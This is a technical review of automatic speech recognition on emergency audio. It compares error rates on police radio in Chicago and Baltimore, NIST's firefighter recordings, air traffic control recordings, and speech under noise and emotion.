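Simulated noise worked as well as recorded noise in training, and plain white noise was worse than none. Including chatter lowered SeamlessM4T's error rate on noisy speech from 46.4% to 45.0%. Simulated echo raised it from 45.9% to 48.0%, perhaps because the simulated rooms didn't resemble the test recordings. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, had better results with a tiny recogniser for cheap microchips. Further training on clean read speech made it much less robust, and they found it necessary to add noise, music, chatter and simulated rooms.

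Even the recorded noise in the *NOPE-HYPE* experiment was added to clean speech. People talking in a noisy place raise their voices, stretch their vowels and move closer to the microphone, and neither kind of mixture includes these changes. CHiME-4 allows a rough check, because one part was spoken in noisy places and another was made by mixing. In Xie and colleagues' results for 11 existing systems, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the mixed part, with an error rate of 5.7%, but seventh on the real part, with 6.6%. The other ten all did better on the real part than on the mixed part. The sentences and speakers may differ somewhat between the parts, but the change in ranking suggests that mixed noise is safer for training a recogniser than for choosing one.

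### What would settle the comparison with people

The existing experiments leave out most of what makes emergency audio difficult. A better experiment would use speech recorded in real noise and echo, at several distances, with and without a second voice, and send it through a single telephone or radio channel. Native listeners and current recognisers would be tested on the same audio. Some listeners would hear it once, as a dispatcher does, and others could replay it. Listeners and recognisers would also get the same preceding conversation and the same list of street names, so that neither had more background information.

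Reporting the speech reception threshold for each condition would show whether recognisers keep their lead over human listeners as echo and other voices are added. If they did, supporters of parity would be right that machines handle these acoustic conditions as well as people do, and the high error rates on police radio would have to come mainly from the radio link, the vocabulary or the way officers speak. If the lead disappeared when a second voice was added, a police department would know to keep a person listening whenever people talk over each other.

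## Police and public safety radio

Police radio is still much harder for speech recognisers than conversation in a noisy restaurant. Off-the-shelf recognisers get a third to a half of the words wrong, or more. Training on local recordings has lowered the error rate to about 27% in Chicago, close to the rate at which human transcribers disagree with each other, although the two rates are only roughly comparable. Some of the difficulty comes from the radio link and some from the messages, which are short and full of numbers, codes and street names.

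### What a radio does to a voice

An officer holds down a button to talk on a two-way radio. The radio may then need a moment to get a frequency, especially on a trunked system, which assigns frequencies from a shared pool to whoever is talking. If the officer speaks too soon, the first word isn't transmitted, and that word is often part of the unit number.

A radio voice channel carries roughly the same frequencies as an old telephone, about 300 to 3,400 hertz. The hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies mostly above that range, so a listener has to guess the consonant from the vowel beside it.

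Digital radios also compress speech with a codec. The codec in P25 Phase 2, a standard for American public safety radio, sends a short description of the voice every 20 milliseconds rather than the waveform. The description gives the voice's pitch, its loudness in several frequency bands, and which bands buzz like a vowel or hiss like an "s". The receiving radio builds a new voice from that description. This takes about 2,450 bits per second, compared with 64,000 for a landline call. It works well for one person speaking in a quiet place, but the description is designed for voices, so the radio may turn a siren or a power saw into a speech-like warble.

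A weak signal causes bit errors. One wrong bit can change the pitch or loudness of a whole 20-millisecond piece of speech. The radio repairs some errors, but when there are too many it repeats the previous piece or goes silent, which listeners hear as a stutter or a dropout.

The messages also differ from ordinary speech. A typical one in Chicago is "two twenty two robert we are on our traffic crash", where "robert" is code for the night shift. A recogniser trained on podcasts and lectures assigns such a sentence a very low prior probability. Air traffic controllers use similar codes and turn-taking, but recognisers make far fewer errors on their radio, probably because the sound is better.

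### Can a recogniser stand in for a listener?

Engineers need human listeners to compare radio systems, which is slow and expensive. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) tested whether a speech recogniser could replace them. They made 60 recordings of a synthetic voice reading New Jersey licence plates in the NATO alphabet ("alfa", "bravo" and so on). They passed the recordings through either P25 Phase 2 or AMR wideband, a mobile phone codec that keeps higher frequencies, and added bursts of bit errors to the coded signal.

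Twenty-nine people recruited online heard each recording once and typed the license plate. Google's speech service and two sizes of Whisper transcribed the same recordings, and a program matched the transcribed words to the nearest letters and digits. The researchers scored each answer by counting the character changes needed to correct it.

Whisper large did about as well as the listeners at the mildest setting, which seems to have had no bit errors. The listeners were clearly better at every larger burst size, and their lead grew as the bursts got longer. Google's service did worse than the listeners at every setting.

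The listeners also did better with AMR wideband than with P25 at every burst size, but Whisper did better with P25 when the bursts were short. An engineer relying on Whisper would have picked P25 for a good link, even though people found it harder to understand.

Some of the machines' errors may come from the matching program. Before looking for letters and digits, it deleted common English words, which normally include "to" and "for". Off-the-shelf recognisers often transcribe "two" and "four" as these words, so the program could have deleted digits that the recogniser had got right except for the spelling. The experiment also used a calm synthetic voice with no background noise.

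Janak and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons of radios in the noise that firefighters work in. The first found that people understood speech better over analogue radios than over digital P25 ones, but in the second, updated P25 radios did better than analogue. Results from one generation of radios may therefore not apply to the next.

### Real and simulated emergencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began testing speech recognisers on public safety radio in 2017, in a series called OpenSAT. Byers and Sadjadi (2019) describe the first round in *2017 Pilot Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluation*. It used about an hour of radio and telephone traffic from a 2007 furniture store fire in Charleston, South Carolina, that killed nine firefighters. Four teams submitted transcripts, with word error rates from 86.5% to 112.5%. Other teams gave up during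 development because their results were so poor. Teams had only about half an hour of matching audio for tuning their systems.

The best team came from Brno University of Technology. To imitate the radio, Karafiát, Baskar and colleagues (2018, *BUT OpenSAT 2017 speech recognition system*) took 2,240 hours of telephone calls and meetings and added noise 7 to 25 dB louder than the speech. They then overloaded the signal, cut its low frequencies and passed it through a European radio codec, because the American one was proprietary. Their recogniser transcribed the dispatchers reasonably well and made most of its errors on the firefighters. The team attributed these errors to the way people change their voices to be heard over noise, and to the firefighters' loose grammar. The dispatchers presumably also had quieter rooms and better microphones.

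For the 2019 round, NIST used a simulation. *2019 OpenSAT Public Safety Communications Simulation* (Delgado, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes about 141 hours of recordings of people playing a board game about rescuing victims from a fire. The players heard background noise through headsets, so they had to talk over it as firefighters do. NIST expected to use this kind of data for several years and measure progress from year to year.

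The Brno team did far better this time, with an error rate of 11.0% on the development recordings from five recognisers combined (Karafiát, Baskar and colleagues, 2020, *BUT Opensat 2019 Speech Recognition System*). A single recogniser trained only on 20.6 hours of recordings of the game had an error rate of 17.0%. Training it on artificially damaged telephone calls and meetings before the game recordings lowered that to 14.2%.

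The 86.5% and 11.0% results, two years apart, are not directly comparable because the later teams had about 40 times as much matching audio, and it was much cleaner. The game recordings came straight from microphones, and the organisers mixed in the background noise at a reduced level. The recordings also kept the high frequencies that a radio removes. When Karafiát and colleagues discarded everything above 4,000 hertz, the error rate of a basic recogniser rose from 14.0% to 15.3%. The simulation reproduced raised voices and urgent teamwork, but not the damage a real radio does to the audio or the fear of people trapped in a fire.

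### The Chicago recordings

*Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* uses about 80,000 hours of real Chicago police radio, downloaded from Broadcastify, a website that archives scanner recordings. The transcribed portion contains 46.2 hours of speech in 62,080 transmissions, averaging 2.7 seconds each. University researchers transcribed 42.5% of the transmissions, and a professional service transcribed the rest.

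The transcribers wrote numbers as spoken. They put square brackets around words they were 50 to 90% sure of, and marked a passage as unintelligible when they were less than 50% sure. The professionals also had a list of street names and police jargon. Before scoring, the researchers removed the brackets, so a word that a transcriber was only 60% sure of counts as correct in the reference transcript.

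The recordings cover 11 of the city's 13 dispatch zones. The researchers used 33.0 hours for training, 6.6 for development and 6.6 for the final test, balanced across zones and between day and night. They kept two zones out of the training data to test how well a recogniser would work in an unfamiliar part of the city. The table gives results on the development recordings.

| Recogniser | Trained on police radio? | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | WER |
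|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | no | 25.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 57.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | no | 26.2% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 51.4% |
| Parakeet TDT, 1.2 billion parameters | no | 22.2% | 21.9% | 4.1% | 48.2% |
| NeMo Conformer, 616 million | no | 29.7% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 53.8% |
| NeMo Conformer, 616 million | yes, fine-tuned | 13.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 27.0% |
| Small network, 41 million | yes, from scratch | 33.6% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 51.9% |

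On the final test, the fine-tuned NeMo model had an error rate of 27.3%. Fine-tuning had more than halved the number of substituted and deleted words but barely changed the number of inserted words, which was already low. Whisper inserts far more words than NeMo, but the researchers didn't fine-tune it, so their results don't show whether training on police radio would stop these insertions.

The small network, trained only on the 33 hours of police radio, nearly matched Whisper large-v3, which had trained on about 5 million hours of other audio. This is the best evidence for retraining. Model size mattered much less than training on police radio. A fine-tuned NeMo model with 120 million parameters had an error rate of 27.7% on the development recordings, less than a percentage point worse than the one five times as large.

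The benefit also carried over to the two zones left out of training, where the error rate was 30 to 31%. These zones have different officers, streets and antennas, but they share the city's codes and speech habits.

Software estimates of sound quality were only weakly related to the error rate, and even more weakly after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that noise removal is unlikely to help much. This agrees with the experiments in which noise-removal programs made modern recognisers less accurate. However, the quality estimator was designed for other kinds of audio and may not capture how a radio codec changes a voice.

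### Which numbers go wrong

Numbers identify units, addresses and types of incident, so they matter more than most words. These are the number errors among each recogniser's ten most common confusions, with the spoken word first:

| NeMo, off the shelf | NeMo, fine-tuned | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| four → for | two → six | two → twenty |
| two → to | seven → eleven | three → thirty |
| two → you | three → two | four → forty |
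| | thirty → three | five → fifty |
| | zero → oh | six → sixty |
| | | zero → and |
| | | one → and |
| | | four → you |

Many of Whisper's errors may come from the way the scoring software spells out numbers. Two of the three errors listed for off-the-shelf NeMo are only spelling differences. The fine-tuned model had learned to spell numbers the police way, and most of its remaining errors replaced one number with another. The researchers published only a ranking of errors, not counts, so these substitutions may have been rarer than before fine-tuning. But they are harder to notice, because a reader can see that "for" should be "four", while "six" in place of "two" still looks like a valid unit number.

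### Is 27% as good as a person?

The fine-tuned model's 27.3% lies between the median transcriber disagreement for the professionals (25.9%) and for the others (28.9%). The researchers describe this as roughly the range of human performance but warn that the model's figure and the disagreement figures are not directly comparable.

Some of the differences favour the people. They had earlier messages as context, and their figure is a median, which the worst recordings barely affect, whereas the recogniser's figure includes every error.

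Others favour the recogniser. The transcribers had to find the speech themselves, and if one missed a transmission, every word in it counted as a disagreement. The recogniser received transmissions that were already cut out. It had also trained on transcripts by the same people who made the test references, so it could learn their spellings and perhaps some of their mistakes.

The reference itself is uncertain too. If d(A, B) is the number of words per hundred that must change to turn transcript A into transcript B, then:

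d(output, truth) ≥ d(output, reference) − d(reference, truth)
d(output, truth) ≤ d(output, reference) + d(reference, truth)

If the reference is wrong in 13 words per hundred, about half the rate at which the professionals disagree, a recogniser that differs from the reference in 27 could differ from what the officers said in as few as 14 or as many as 40. The study therefore shows that the recogniser agrees with transcribers about as well as they agree with each other, but not that it transcribes police radio as accurately as they do.

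The transcribers disagreed about the "unintelligible" mark more than about any other item, and the scoring treated it as a word. Whisper and NeMo didn't have the mark in their vocabularies, so the scoring counted an error wherever the reference contained one, even if they had written the right words.

### Newer recognisers and a second city

Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, tested a newer recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on 2.25 hours of the Chicago recordings and 2.29 hours from Baltimore. Off the shelf, it had error rates of 34.4% for Chicago and 36.1% for Baltimore.

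These results look much better than those from 2024, but part of the improvement comes from the scoring. Chaparala and colleagues wrote extra rules so that "ten four", "10-4" and "104" would count as the same. Under these rules, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 43.5% in Chicago, compared with 50.8% in the 2024 test and 72.9% without any text normalisation. The recogniser was the same in both years, so the drop of about 7 points since 2024 comes from the different rules and a smaller sample. Qwen3-ASR's 9-point lead over Whisper is a better measure of progress. Nobody has rescored the human transcripts under the new rules, so Qwen3-ASR's 34.4% can't be compared with the older figures for transcriber disagreement.

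The team also looked for a way to train on police radio without paying for transcripts. In a method called pseudo-labelling, a recogniser transcribes a large amount of audio, software discards the transcripts that look bad, and the recogniser trains on the rest as if people had written them. The team had about 24 hours of training audio from each city.

| Training | Qwen3-ASR, Chicago | Whisper, Chicago | Qwen3-ASR, Baltimore | Whisper, Baltimore |
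|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 43.5% | 36.1% | 36.9% |
| Its own transcripts, nearly all kept | 31.5% | 39.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Its own transcripts, filtered by a language model | 30.5% | 39.1% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| The other recogniser's transcripts, filtered the same way | 32.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Only its own transcripts with a WER of 20% or less | 27.0% | 35.7% | 32.8% | 35.2% |

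The last row shows the best case, because it uses human transcripts to decide which machine transcripts to keep. Without human transcripts, the best result in Chicago was 30.5%. That gain requires very little from a department. In Baltimore the gains were smaller, and both recognisers improved more when trained on each other's transcripts than on their own.

The language model filtered the transcripts by whether their text sounded like police radio. It had no access to the audio, so it could accept a wrong transcript that sounded plausible. When the team repeated the process three times, the filter accepted more transcripts in each round, but these contained more errors. Chaparala and colleagues suspect that the recogniser was learning to produce text that looked more like police talk but was no more accurate. Even so, its error rate on the test recordings fell slightly.

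Filtering by the recognisers' own confidence scores worked less well. In most cases it removed almost nothing and left the transcripts about as inaccurate as before. The exception was Whisper in Chicago, where dropping less than an hour and a half of audio cut the error rate of the training transcripts from 61.8% to 41.3%. Confidence scores may therefore catch a complete breakdown but miss ordinary mistakes.

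A preliminary test suggests that training on one city's radio does little to improve recognition in another. Fine-tuning Whisper on human transcripts from Baltimore raised its error rate in Chicago from 111% to 119%, and training on Chicago lowered its error rate in Baltimore only from 89% to 86%. This is weak evidence, because the starting rates are far above those in the main experiment and something else was probably going wrong. The result is consistent with the idea that a recogniser has to learn local streets and codes, so a small department may not be able to use a system trained in a large city.

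### Live use beside Interstate 65

Researchers at Purdue University ran live radio through a speech recogniser to help Indiana's traffic managers find crashes on rural roads without cameras. *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures* (Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial along 71 miles of Interstate 65. From 12 May to 30 June 2025, scanners recorded more than 100,000 police, fire and ambulance transmissions. Whisper Turbo transcribed them, and a program sent an email whenever a message mentioned both the interstate and an incident such as a crash or fire.

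To measure accuracy, the team transcribed 2,907 recordings by hand and averaged the error rates of the individual messages.

| Recogniser | All messages | More than 10 words | More than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Turbo | 71.7% | 39.9% | 33.2% |
| Whisper medium | 82.5% | 45.1% | 37.2% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 63.8% | 45.8% | 38.7% |

The averages in the first column exaggerate the problem, because a two-word reply counts as much as a long dispatch and can have an error rate far above 100%. Whisper Turbo's median error rate was 50.0%. The Chicago researchers divided total errors by total words, so their results shouldn't be compared directly with these. The improvement on longer messages still matters, because messages that describe a crash tend to be long.

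The trial's best result came on 27 June, when a dispatcher reported a lorry driving north with a burning axle. Whisper got 98% of the words right, including the mile marker, which the dispatcher gave twice. The fire caused a queue of nearly ten miles but never appeared in the state's information system for drivers. The example shows what such a system can do at its best, but the researchers chose it, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the system misses an incident.

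Alerts took 59 seconds on average to arrive, and the team estimates that 90% arrive within 96 seconds. That is fast enough to warn drivers about a queue, but a dispatcher talking to an officer needs the transcript immediately. Over the whole trial, the program flagged 87 transmissions. It mapped 37 using the mile marker, the researchers mapped another 40 by hand, and they couldn't locate the other ten.

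Gartner and colleagues recommend filtering out short messages and those with low confidence scores. The median confidence score was 46% near Gary and 52% in Indianapolis, so each site would need its own cut-off. But they compared confidence with message length, not accuracy, and the results from Chicago and Baltimore suggest that a transcript with a high confidence score can still be wrong.

They conclude that the method is feasible but not ready for wide use. Nobody has yet measured how accurately it locates incidents or how many it misses. They also think it would be better in the long term to skip speech recognition and send traffic managers the notes that dispatchers already type into their computers.

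### Is fine-tuning enough?

The Chicago results don't show how far training could reduce errors. The 2024 study fine-tuned models that are now old, and the 2026 study trained Qwen3-ASR on machine-made transcripts. It would be useful to train a current recogniser on 1, 3, 10 and 33 hours of the human transcripts and test each version on the same recordings. If the error rate stopped falling after ten hours, a department would know not to pay for more transcripts. An error rate still falling at 33 hours would mean that a shortage of data explains part of the remaining error.

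The test also needs a more accurate reference transcript. Researchers could record officers with a second microphone on their uniforms as they speak over the radio. Transcribers could then work from the clean recording instead of guessing at words the radio made unintelligible. Logs of units and addresses would help check the transcribed numbers, which should have a separate error rate.

Experienced dispatchers should then hear the radio version of the same messages, some one transmission at a time and others with the preceding conversation. The recogniser should be tested under both conditions too. If dispatchers without context also missed about a quarter of the words, the limit would be the sound quality, and further training on single transmissions would help little. It would then be better to invest in a recogniser that can use the earlier conversation, or in a better radio link. If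 those dispatchers missed only a tenth, the recogniser could still improve a lot on the same audio.

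## Air traffic control radio

Retraining a recogniser is more likely to work on air traffic control radio than on police radio, because controllers and pilots follow a phrasebook, and researchers have public recordings to train on and years of European Union funding. Retrained recognisers now get about 1% of words wrong on simulated traffic. On real transmissions picked up by a receiver, the best error rates are mostly between 13% and 25%, and a recogniser can still miss which aircraft an instruction was for.

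### A phrasebook spoken fast

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the standard wording for air traffic control radio. A controller normally gives a call sign (the aircraft's spoken name), a command and a value, as in "skytravel eight four juliett descend six thousand feet". The pilot then repeats the important parts (a readback) so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding.

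Air traffic control speech is difficult to recognise. *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* (Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert, 2026) gives an average rate of six words per second, compared with four in ordinary conversation. Many speakers use English as a second language. The very high frequency (VHF) radios send an analogue signal, which does not pass through a codec as digital police radio does, but picks up static and interference.

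In *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Motlicek and colleagues (2020) estimate that an hour of raw air traffic recording takes eight to ten hours to transcribe and contains only 10 to 15 minutes of speech, so one hour of actual speech takes about a week of work to transcribe. ATCO2, a project funded by the European Union, therefore transcribed more than 5,000 hours of radio automatically. Only about an hour of it, with human transcripts, is free to use, and many later studies test on that hour.

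### Results from 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Airbus ran a competition on real, mostly French-accented radio traffic. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) reports that 22 teams received 40 hours of transcribed speech and submitted results on another five hours. The best word error rate was 7.62%. Almost all the teams used a vocabulary of only about 2,200 words.

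The same team was also best at finding call signs, with an F1 score of 82.41%. F1 combines the share of reported call signs that were right with the share of spoken call signs that the system found. Call signs suffer more than single words because, as *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) points out, they usually have three to eight words and one error spoils the whole name. If each word has an independent chance e of being wrong, a call sign of n words comes through intact with probability

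P(intact) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 6%, that is 83% for three words and 61% for eight.

The competition was fairly easy in one respect, because Airbus drew the training and test messages at random from the same recordings. Teams that added radio traffic from other collections gained nothing or did worse. Pellegrini and colleagues thought the test was too similar to the training data and recommended using different airports next time.

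Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues showed how much this matters. They trained the same type of recogniser on different collections and tested it on four.

| Training audio | Vienna | Prague | Airbus | ATCOSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks and read sentences, about 1,500 hours | 95.8% | 43.3% | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| ATCOSIM, Vienna, Prague and other Czech traffic, 39 hours | 7.5% | 8.7% | 66.7% | 8.1% |
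| Airbus, American traffic and cockpit commands, 138 hours | 30.2% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 19.6% |
| Both air traffic sets, 176 hours | 6.6% | 7.9% | 14.4% | 5.2% |

The recogniser did well only on collections that had contributed to its training. On the Vienna recordings, training on 39 hours that included Viennese traffic led to a quarter as many errors as training on 138 hours from elsewhere. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues attributed such differences to accent, but the airports, place names and recording equipment differed too.

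Local names caused a problem in Prague, where 3.3% of the words were missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, so it could not transcribe them. A version that assembled words from smaller pieces lowered the error rate from 7.9% to 5.1%.

Error rates were much higher on noisy recordings. *Grammar Based Speaker Role Identification for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (Prasad, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues, 2021) tested speech recognition on just under two hours of audio from LiveATC, a website that streams what local receivers pick up. The recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 dB. A recogniser trained on 66 hours of similar radio had error rates of 38.2% for controllers and 44% for pilots. With more data and a separate model for each role, the rates fell to 30.3% and 40.3%.

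All these systems predate Whisper, so their error rates are out of date. Accuracy still drops from one collection to another in newer recognisers.

### Simulated and off-air recordings

*Whisper-ATC* (van Doorn, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison. It fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on ATCOSIM, which contains ten hours of speech from ten controllers in a simulator, and on the free one-hour portion of ATCO2, which volunteers recorded from radio transmissions with simple antennas.

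| Fine-tuned on | ATCO2, off air | ATCOSIM, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.03% | 16.74% |
| ATCO2, 0.86 hours | 14.66% | 15.84% |
| ATCOSIM, 8.37 hours | 34.34% | 1.19% |
| Both | 13.46% | 1.17% |

After training on each dataset's own audio, the recogniser made about twelve times as many errors on ATCO2's off-air recordings as on ATCOSIM's simulator recordings. Sound quality explains only part of this gap. The two error rates were much closer before this training, and ATCOSIM provided nearly ten times as much training audio. Its random split also put the same ten voices in the training and test sets. When van Doorn and colleagues kept two controllers out of training, the error rate was 3.88%, more than three times the rate with the random split. The ATCO2 test set was only 14 minutes long, so a few bad clips could also have shifted its error rate.

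Training only on simulator audio raised the error rate on real traffic recorded off the air by ten percentage points. Similarly, a police department that retrained a recogniser on staged exercises, because they are easier to record and share, could make it less accurate on real radio traffic.

In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) found the same contrast with Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer type of recogniser that has a language-model decoder. After fine-tuning, its error rate was 1.18% on ATCOSIM but 16.70% on real Czech traffic, even with messages of fewer than four words excluded. An older system had reached 17.56% on the full Czech collection. The two Czech tests are not identical, but they give little sign that a stronger language model solves the problem.

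Training on local recordings helps much more. Van Doorn and colleagues transcribed about three hours of audio from Dutch control towers and trained Whisper on 2 hours and 23 minutes of it, which cut the error rate from 32.02% to 13.28%. All the recordings came from a single week, so many voices probably appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Pilots and unfamiliar accents

Pilots are consistently harder to transcribe than controllers. In the Airbus competition, the winner's error rate was 10.5% for pilots and 5.5% for controllers. Pellegrini and colleagues attribute the gap to the wider range of voices and accents among pilots, since most of the controllers were French and French accents were the most common in the training data. Pilots also speak from noisy cockpits, but noise is unlikely to be the only cause, because Wüstenbecker and colleagues found a similar gap (18.3% for pilots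 and 10.2% for controllers) on streams of people role-playing air traffic control online, where nobody was in a real cockpit.

In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025), Wee, Wong and colleagues from Singapore's air force trained the small version of Whisper on 37 hours of Southeast Asian-accented radio traffic. The trained model had an error rate of 9.82% on that kind of speech, 51.11% on ATCOSIM and 57.35% on ATCO2.

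These figures probably exaggerate the effect of accent. A Whisper model that van Doorn's team had fine-tuned on ATCO2 had an error rate of 37.62% on ATCO2 in the Singapore test, compared with 14.66% for a similar model in the team's own tests. The team split every number into single digits before scoring. On their ATCO2 test, this and other clean-up lowered the error rate of off-the-shelf Whisper from 71.62% to 29.05%. The retrained model still did best on local speech in the Singapore test, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to accent, place names or number format.

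### Cheaper training data in 2026

Several teams have tried to avoid the cost of human transcripts. Wüstenbecker and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of those online games from YouTube. Three recognisers transcribed the audio, and a language model merged the transcripts and removed chatter. A small recogniser trained on the remaining 464 hours had an error rate of 21.1% on ATCO2, against 35.6% for an older one trained on a smaller set of human transcripts. So training on a large amount of loosely matching audio with imperfect transcripts can work better than training on a small amount of carefully transcribed audio, at least when the latter comes from other airports and a simulator.

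*ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Whisper for a Singaporean training simulator, mostly on synthetic speech. Off-the-shelf recognisers had error rates of up to 107.80% on local aviation speech, compared with 23.45% for the trained model.

*An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (Park and Yang, 2026) measures what synthetic speech adds to real recordings. It uses 963 transmissions from the tower at Daytona Beach, Florida, totaling less than an hour of speech.

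| Training for Whisper large-v3 | WER | Whole call signs right | Runways right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.84% | – | – |
| 41 minutes of local radio | 26.09% | 79 of 133 | 61 of 74 |
| The same, plus 288 synthetic messages | 21.88% | 76 of 133 | 66 of 74 |

Whisper improved substantially with 41 minutes of local radio. Some of the improvement may come from a change in how it writes numbers, but the share of operational details it got right also rose from 49% to 66% under scoring rules that treat "25R" and "two five right" as the same.

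The synthetic speech lowered the word error rate by another four points, yet the recogniser got three fewer call signs right. That loss is too small to mean much, but there was no gain on the words that identify the aircraft. The four-point improvement is also doubtful, because when Park and Yang repeated the training five times with different random starting conditions, synthetic speech helped in three runs and hurt in two, and the average gain was 0.9 points. Many of the studies described here trained each system once, so differences of a few points between systems may also be luck.

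Extracting details from a correct transcript is a separate problem. On 56 written messages, Chung's system scored 0.955 out of 1 for call signs, but 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values such as altitudes. Some of the errors came from inconsistent labels. For instance, the reference included "at" in "at one four knots" and the system didn't. Chung also cites an earlier test of spotting wrong readbacks, in which people were right 95.6% of the time and an automated system 59.9%.

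### Using the list of nearby aircraft

A recogniser for air traffic control can draw on evidence from outside the recording. Radar and the position signals that aircraft broadcast show which ones are in the area, and a call sign that matches none of them is almost certainly a mistake. Prasad and colleagues and two related papers, *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) and *A two-step approach to leverage contextual data* (2022), describe the main steps:

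1. Software takes the time and place of the transmission and looks up the aircraft nearby. The list might contain TVS84J, QTR5JH and WZZ6276.
2. It expands each code into the ways people might say it. TVS84J becomes "skytravel eight four juliett" or "tango victor sierra eight four juliett", along with shortened forms.
3. During recognition, the software makes those word sequences more probable. In terms of Bayes' theorem, it replaces a general prior with one for this piece of sky at this moment.
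4. Afterwards, it compares the call sign in the transcript with the list and can replace it with the closest match.

If the recogniser writes "skytravel eight nine juliett", the software corrects "nine" to "four", because the transcript differs from TVS84J by one word and from the other two callsigns by at least four.

Van Doorn and colleagues used a simpler method, giving off-the-shelf Whisper a written prompt with aviation terms, the spelling alphabet and, for ATCO2, nearby call signs and waypoints. The word error rate on ATCO2 fell by about a sixth, from 29.05% to 24.03%. Prompts without surveillance data lowered the rate on ATCOSIM by only 1.2 points and raised it on the Dutch recordings by 3.1 points. Most of the improvement on ATCO2 therefore probably came from the list of call signs, though the experiment did not test the list alone or measure errors on call signs separately.

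The method has a serious weakness when two aircraft have similar call signs. If TVS89J were also nearby, "skytravel eight nine juliett" would match it perfectly, and the software would assign the instruction to the wrong aircraft without warning. The closest match is also always wrong when the correct aircraft is missing from the list. A safer system would flag a call sign as uncertain when two candidates are close or none fits well.

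Researchers can also use the list to select training data. Prasad and colleagues had a recogniser transcribe 377 hours of radio and kept only the 66 hours in which it had written the call sign of an aircraft known to be nearby. This is a better check than the text-only filter in the Chicago and Baltimore experiments. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built a 203-hour collection with 922 call signs in much the same way. However, such filtering discards messages in which the recogniser garbled the call sign, which are the most useful ones for training it.

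### What police and emergency services can borrow

The case for local training data also applies to police radio. Less than an hour of local speech made a large difference in Daytona Beach, as did a few hours in the Netherlands. Police departments will probably need more, because officers use a wider vocabulary and describe people, vehicles and events in their own words. In Chicago, the error rate was still 27% after training on 33 hours of speech.

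Lists of likely names could also help with some police radio traffic. Dispatchers know which units are on duty, which incidents are open and often where the cars are, so software could check unit numbers and street names against that information, as it checks call signs in air traffic control. This would address the number errors that remained after fine-tuning in Chicago. It would not help with descriptions of suspects, and matching is most dangerous when numbers are similar, as they often are for patrol units in one district, whose numbers may differ by a single digit.

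Very little of this helps with emergency callers. They don't use set phrases or call signs, and a recogniser can't train on their voices in advance. A map of streets near the caller's phone could help it recognise an address, but not a description of what has happened there. Recognisers already make up to twice as many errors on pilots as on controllers, even though pilots are trained and follow set wording, so callers are likely to be harder still.

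### Separating the wording from the radio

Air traffic control differs from police work in both wording and radio equipment, so existing results can't show which difference matters more. To separate the two, researchers could have the same speakers act out controller and police messages, then send both kinds over a VHF aircraft radio and a digital police radio. They would fine-tune one recogniser on equal amounts of all four combinations and score each by the same rules. If police messages caused more errors on both radios, police departments would gain most from vocabulary lists and local transcripts. If errors depended mainly on the radio, a better radio link would help more.

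Tests on real radio traffic should use airports or police districts that are absent from the training data, and should report errors on call signs, unit numbers and addresses separately from errors on other words. Each test should be run with and without the list of aircraft or units, to show how many names the list corrects and how often it replaces a right name with a wrong one.

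## Shouting, fear and other emotion in the voice

Unlike pilots and controllers, who learn to keep their voices level, people who phone for help may shout, sob, gasp or whisper, and each changes the sound that reaches a recogniser. In recordings of actors, shouting and fear raised error rates a good deal. In clips from online video, angry and frightened voices were easier to transcribe than joyful ones. These results conflict less than they seem, and neither gives an error rate for a frightened person speaking close to a phone.

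### What effort and emotion do to a voice

People speak louder in noise without deciding to. Researchers call this the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911. *Vocal plasticity in harbour seal pups*, a study of seals that also summarises research on people, puts the start of the effect at about 43 dB of background noise, roughly the level of a quiet office. Above that, each extra decibel of noise makes a speaker about 0.65 dB louder:

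rise in voice level = 0.65 × (noise level − 43.3)

In 80 dB of noise, about what a person hears beside heavy traffic, the formula gives a voice 24 dB louder than in the office. But the noise is 37 dB louder, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 13 dB worse.

As speakers get louder, their pitch rises, their speech slows down, and the resonances that distinguish vowels shift, according to *Spectro-temporal vs. spectral features to predict the lombard gain in Mandarin Chinese*. *Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language* reports that speakers stretch their vowels more against chatter than against white noise, and change their voices more when someone is listening. A louder voice carries more of its energy at high frequencies. The seal study reports that the extra high-frequency energy helps listeners, but the higher pitch does not. People understand Lombard speech better than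 speech produced in quiet, even at the same signal-to-noise ratio (*Design and Development of a Spanish Hearing Test for Speech in Noise*).

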